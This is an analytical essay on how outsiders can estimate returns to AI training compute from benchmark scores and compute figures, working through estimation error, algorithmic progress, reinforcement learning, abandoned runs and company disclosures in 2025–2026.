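When Epoch AI knows too little for either method, it sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves of score against compute fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch tested this on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

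Epoch warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the estimates are themselves derived from the scores. This seems to exclude GPT-4.5, the model that sceptics of scaling cite most. Epoch's list of large models puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, apparently on the basis of its scores. A value of G calculated from that number would mostly reflect Epoch's fitted curve.

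Epoch grades its database entries by 90 percent intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The grade applies to the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade indicates.

Few compute estimates have been published for the frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations gives 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to the same summary, frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest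 runs should have passed 3 × 10^27 operations by September. Either companies have trained such models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute, or growth has slowed. Knowing which is true would help determine whether the past year's gains came from scale.

### Working the error through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 10 points above its predecessor and took ten times the compute, so the true G is 10. An outsider knows the scores but has to estimate each model's compute, and each estimate may be off by up to a factor of 3. If the outsider estimates triple the older model's true compute and a third of the newer model's, the estimated ratio is 10/9, or about 1.1. If both errors go the other way, it is 90. The outsider's estimate of G could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to about 219 points.

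These bounds are extreme because they require both estimates to be wrong by the full factor in opposite directions. With Epoch's "confident" grade, each estimate has roughly a 5 percent chance of being at least three times too high and the same chance of being at least three times too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that both estimates are that far off in the directions that produce a ratio of 1.1 or less is about 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. Errors can also cancel. An analyst who assumes 40 percent utilization for both models, when both ran at 30 percent, still gets the right ratio.

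Assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale gives a milder result. On that scale, the error in the ratio is √2 times the error in each estimate, so a factor of 3 becomes 3^√2, or about 4.7. The table gives the results for each of Epoch's grades, still with a true ratio of 10 and a gain of 10 points.

| Compute estimates | Apparent ratio | Apparent G |
|---|---|---|
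| Exact | 10 | 10 |
| Within a factor of 3, worst case | 1.1 to 90 | 5 to 219 |
| "Confident", independent errors | 2.1 to 47 | 6 to 31 |
| "Likely", independent errors | 0.4 to 260 | Undetermined |
| "Speculative", independent errors | 0.08 to 1,300 | Undetermined |

For the two lower grades, the range of ratios extends below 1, so the outsider can't even be sure that the newer model took more compute, and a value of G calculated from two speculative estimates is useless.

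If developers filed exact compute, the only uncertainty left would be in the scores. Suppose each score is accurate to within 2.5 points, roughly Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5. The difference between two scores is then accurate to within about 3.5 points, so G is between 6.5 and 13.5. That range is 7 points wide, while the best grade of compute estimate gives a range 25 points wide even if the scores have no error.

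A slowdown is harder to establish because it takes three models, and the middle model's compute is used to calculate both values of G. Suppose each model improves by 10 points on the last with ten times the compute. If an outsider estimates the middle model's compute at a third of the true figure, the compute ratios become 3.3 and 30, and G seems to fall from 19 to 7 even though returns are constant. If the estimate is three times the true figure, G seems to rise from 7 to 19.

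Exact compute figures would remove this problem, but the middle score also counts twice in the change in G, so scores accurate to within 2.5 points would leave that change uncertain by about 6 points. Researchers could detect a fall from 15 to 5 but not one from 15 to 10, so they would still need a longer series of models or larger jumps in compute between them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a real test, because Meta published their sizes and the amount of training data. Training the three models took about 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and they score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on Epoch's index. G is 10.8 between the smallest and middle models and 4.5 between the middle and largest.

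The result appears to confirm the sceptic's claim, and all three models used nearly the same methods and data, but the intervals on the scores are wide. The smallest model's is the widest, from 104 to 121. If the errors are independent, the 6-point fall in G has an uncertainty of about 14 points. The largest model also used less than 40 percent of the compute at which the state laws apply. The state filings contributed nothing to this example, but it does show how much an outsider can do once a company publishes parameter and token counts.

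### Better methods and better data

The Llama models came out together, but a developer's successive models usually come out months apart, with better algorithms and data each time. G attributes all of the improvement to compute.

Suppose two models are a year apart, and the later one used ten times the compute and scored 10 points higher. If better methods made each operation three times as productive over that year, effective compute grew thirtyfold, and the score rose 6.8 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If methods improved sixtyfold, the top of the range that outsiders have published, the score rose 3.6 points for each tenfold increase.

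Adjusting every generation by the same factor would lower all values of G without changing the trend, but the pace at which methods improve can vary. If two successive generations each gain 10 points from ten times the compute, while methods improve threefold in the first interval and tenfold in the second, raw G stays at 10 but adjusted G falls from 6.8 to 5. Faster improvement in methods has masked a decline in returns to compute. Slower improvement can have the opposite effect, making raw G fall when adjusted G does not.

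Filings don't help much here. A developer may mention a new data mixture in a system card without reporting how much it helped, and a summary under AB 2013 doesn't include the number of tokens a model processed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses capability scores to estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement, but the estimate also requires compute figures, so errors in C enter the calculation a second time. The developer could measure the adjustment directly by training one small model with last year's methods and another with this year's. Companies presumably run such comparisons all the time, but neither state asks for them.

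### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

xAI's models illustrate what happens when the mix of training changes. Epoch estimates 3.0 × 10^25 operations for Grok 2, 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Their scores are 130.8, 139.1 and 146.9. Between the first two, G is 7. Between the last two, it is 217.

Grok 4 gained nearly 8 points with hardly any more estimated compute, presumably because xAI used more reinforcement learning and better methods, so the result doesn't show that returns on compute rose thirtyfold. The formula is also unreliable when the compute ratio is close to 1, because small errors then change G enormously. If Grok 4 took 1.5 × 10^27 operations, three times Epoch's estimate, G would be 15.

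A proper test would use separate figures for each stage, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute could still produce large gains after the same increase in pretraining compute no longer did, or vice versa. Adding the stages together can also change G. Suppose the first model used 10^26 operations for pretraining and 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and the second used 5 × 10^26 for each. Pretraining compute grew fivefold and the total about ninefold. For a gain of 10 points, G is 14 using pretraining alone and 10 using the total.

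The legal count includes all later training, while Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. If a researcher took one model's figure from a future filing and the other's from Epoch's database, the difference in definitions alone could change G.

### Runs that never led to a release

The formula uses only released models, and the filings rarely reveal unreleased ones. Outsiders may also disagree about whether to count the compute used on those. Suppose a company succeeds at its first attempt with 10^26 operations. For the next model, it abandons two runs of 10^27 operations before a third run of the same size succeeds. The second successful run used ten times as much compute as the first, but all three runs together used thirty times as much. If the second model scores 10 points higher, G is 10 when only the successful runs count and 6.8 when the abandoned runs count too. An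 engineer asking whether scaling works would want the first figure, while an investor would want the one that includes the abandoned runs.

Some of the best evidence about such runs comes from executives. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

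From this, outsiders learned that a run was planned, when it was due to start and why it didn't start then. SB 53 did not require any of that to be disclosed. The information will help people interpret charts of model scores in 2027. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points, so a late Claude model could look like a small slowdown on a plot of scores against dates. The delay would not affect a plot of scores against compute. A test of the sceptic's claim would need the planned size of the run and the loss Anthropic expected, and Amodei disclosed neither.

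Anthropic also announced that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This is a confounder because if fewer people work on better training methods, the next model may gain less per tenfold increase in compute even though the returns on compute itself haven't changed.

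Amodei was arguing for legislation to slow AI development, and the delay supports his case that Anthropic already acts on its principles. Still, the dates are probably reliable. Many employees would know if they were false, and SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk arguably covers statements about a delay that the company presents as a safety measure. His broader remarks are weaker evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. That is an insider's view of the pace of progress, and it could be true whether returns on compute were rising or falling.

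Investor documents contain more information about AI companies' spending than about their models. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing in May 2026 disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for access to its Colossus computing clusters, according to inter.capital. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This growth is not a reliable measure of how fast training runs are growing, because much of the money pays for answering customers' questions.

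Even a separate figure for training doesn't give the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, that would buy about 29 runs of that size, one run of 2.9 × 10^27 operations, or a great many experiments and a few modest models. The last is closest to how OpenAI used its research compute in 2024, most of which went to research and experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The explorer estimates how much compute five leading developers use in total, which sets an upper limit, usually a very high one, on the size of their largest runs.

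Press reports can supply the outcome of a run when the company doesn't disclose it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. According to the same article, GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each generation being about a hundred times larger than the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining.

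Without the press reports, a reader might attribute GPT-5's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index to a much larger training run. If GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, the logarithm in the formula is negative and G has no sensible meaning for that pair. But You was giving his belief about what OpenAI thought, which is much weaker evidence than a record of predicted and actual loss.

### Whether capability trends are enough

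Testing a scaling claim with the filings may be unnecessary for most people, who want to know whether AI is getting better and how fast. The capability trend shows that directly. The frontier of Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Epoch extends the line to the end of 2026 without using compute figures and gets a score of about 170, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176. A company deciding whether to prepare for more capable models, or a legislator worried about hacking, may need little more than this trend.

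Indexes have weaknesses even for this purpose, since a high score and a steady trend don't guarantee that a model can replace a worker. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

The trend can't replace compute data in a test of the sceptic's claim, though. The same straight line of 14 points a year gives a G of about 20 if training compute grows fivefold a year, 14 if it grows tenfold and 47 if it only doubles. The line is also consistent with falling returns on compute, as long as companies increase their spending or improve their methods fast enough to compensate.

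Whether the 14 points a year come from larger training runs or better methods matters in practice when the supply of compute changes. Suppose a chip shortage or a law on the pace of AI development held training runs at their present size for a year. Progress would stop if it came entirely from larger runs, but would continue at the same rate if it came entirely from better methods. The past trend is equally consistent with both explanations, so a legislator who wants to know what a limit on compute would achieve also needs the compute figures.
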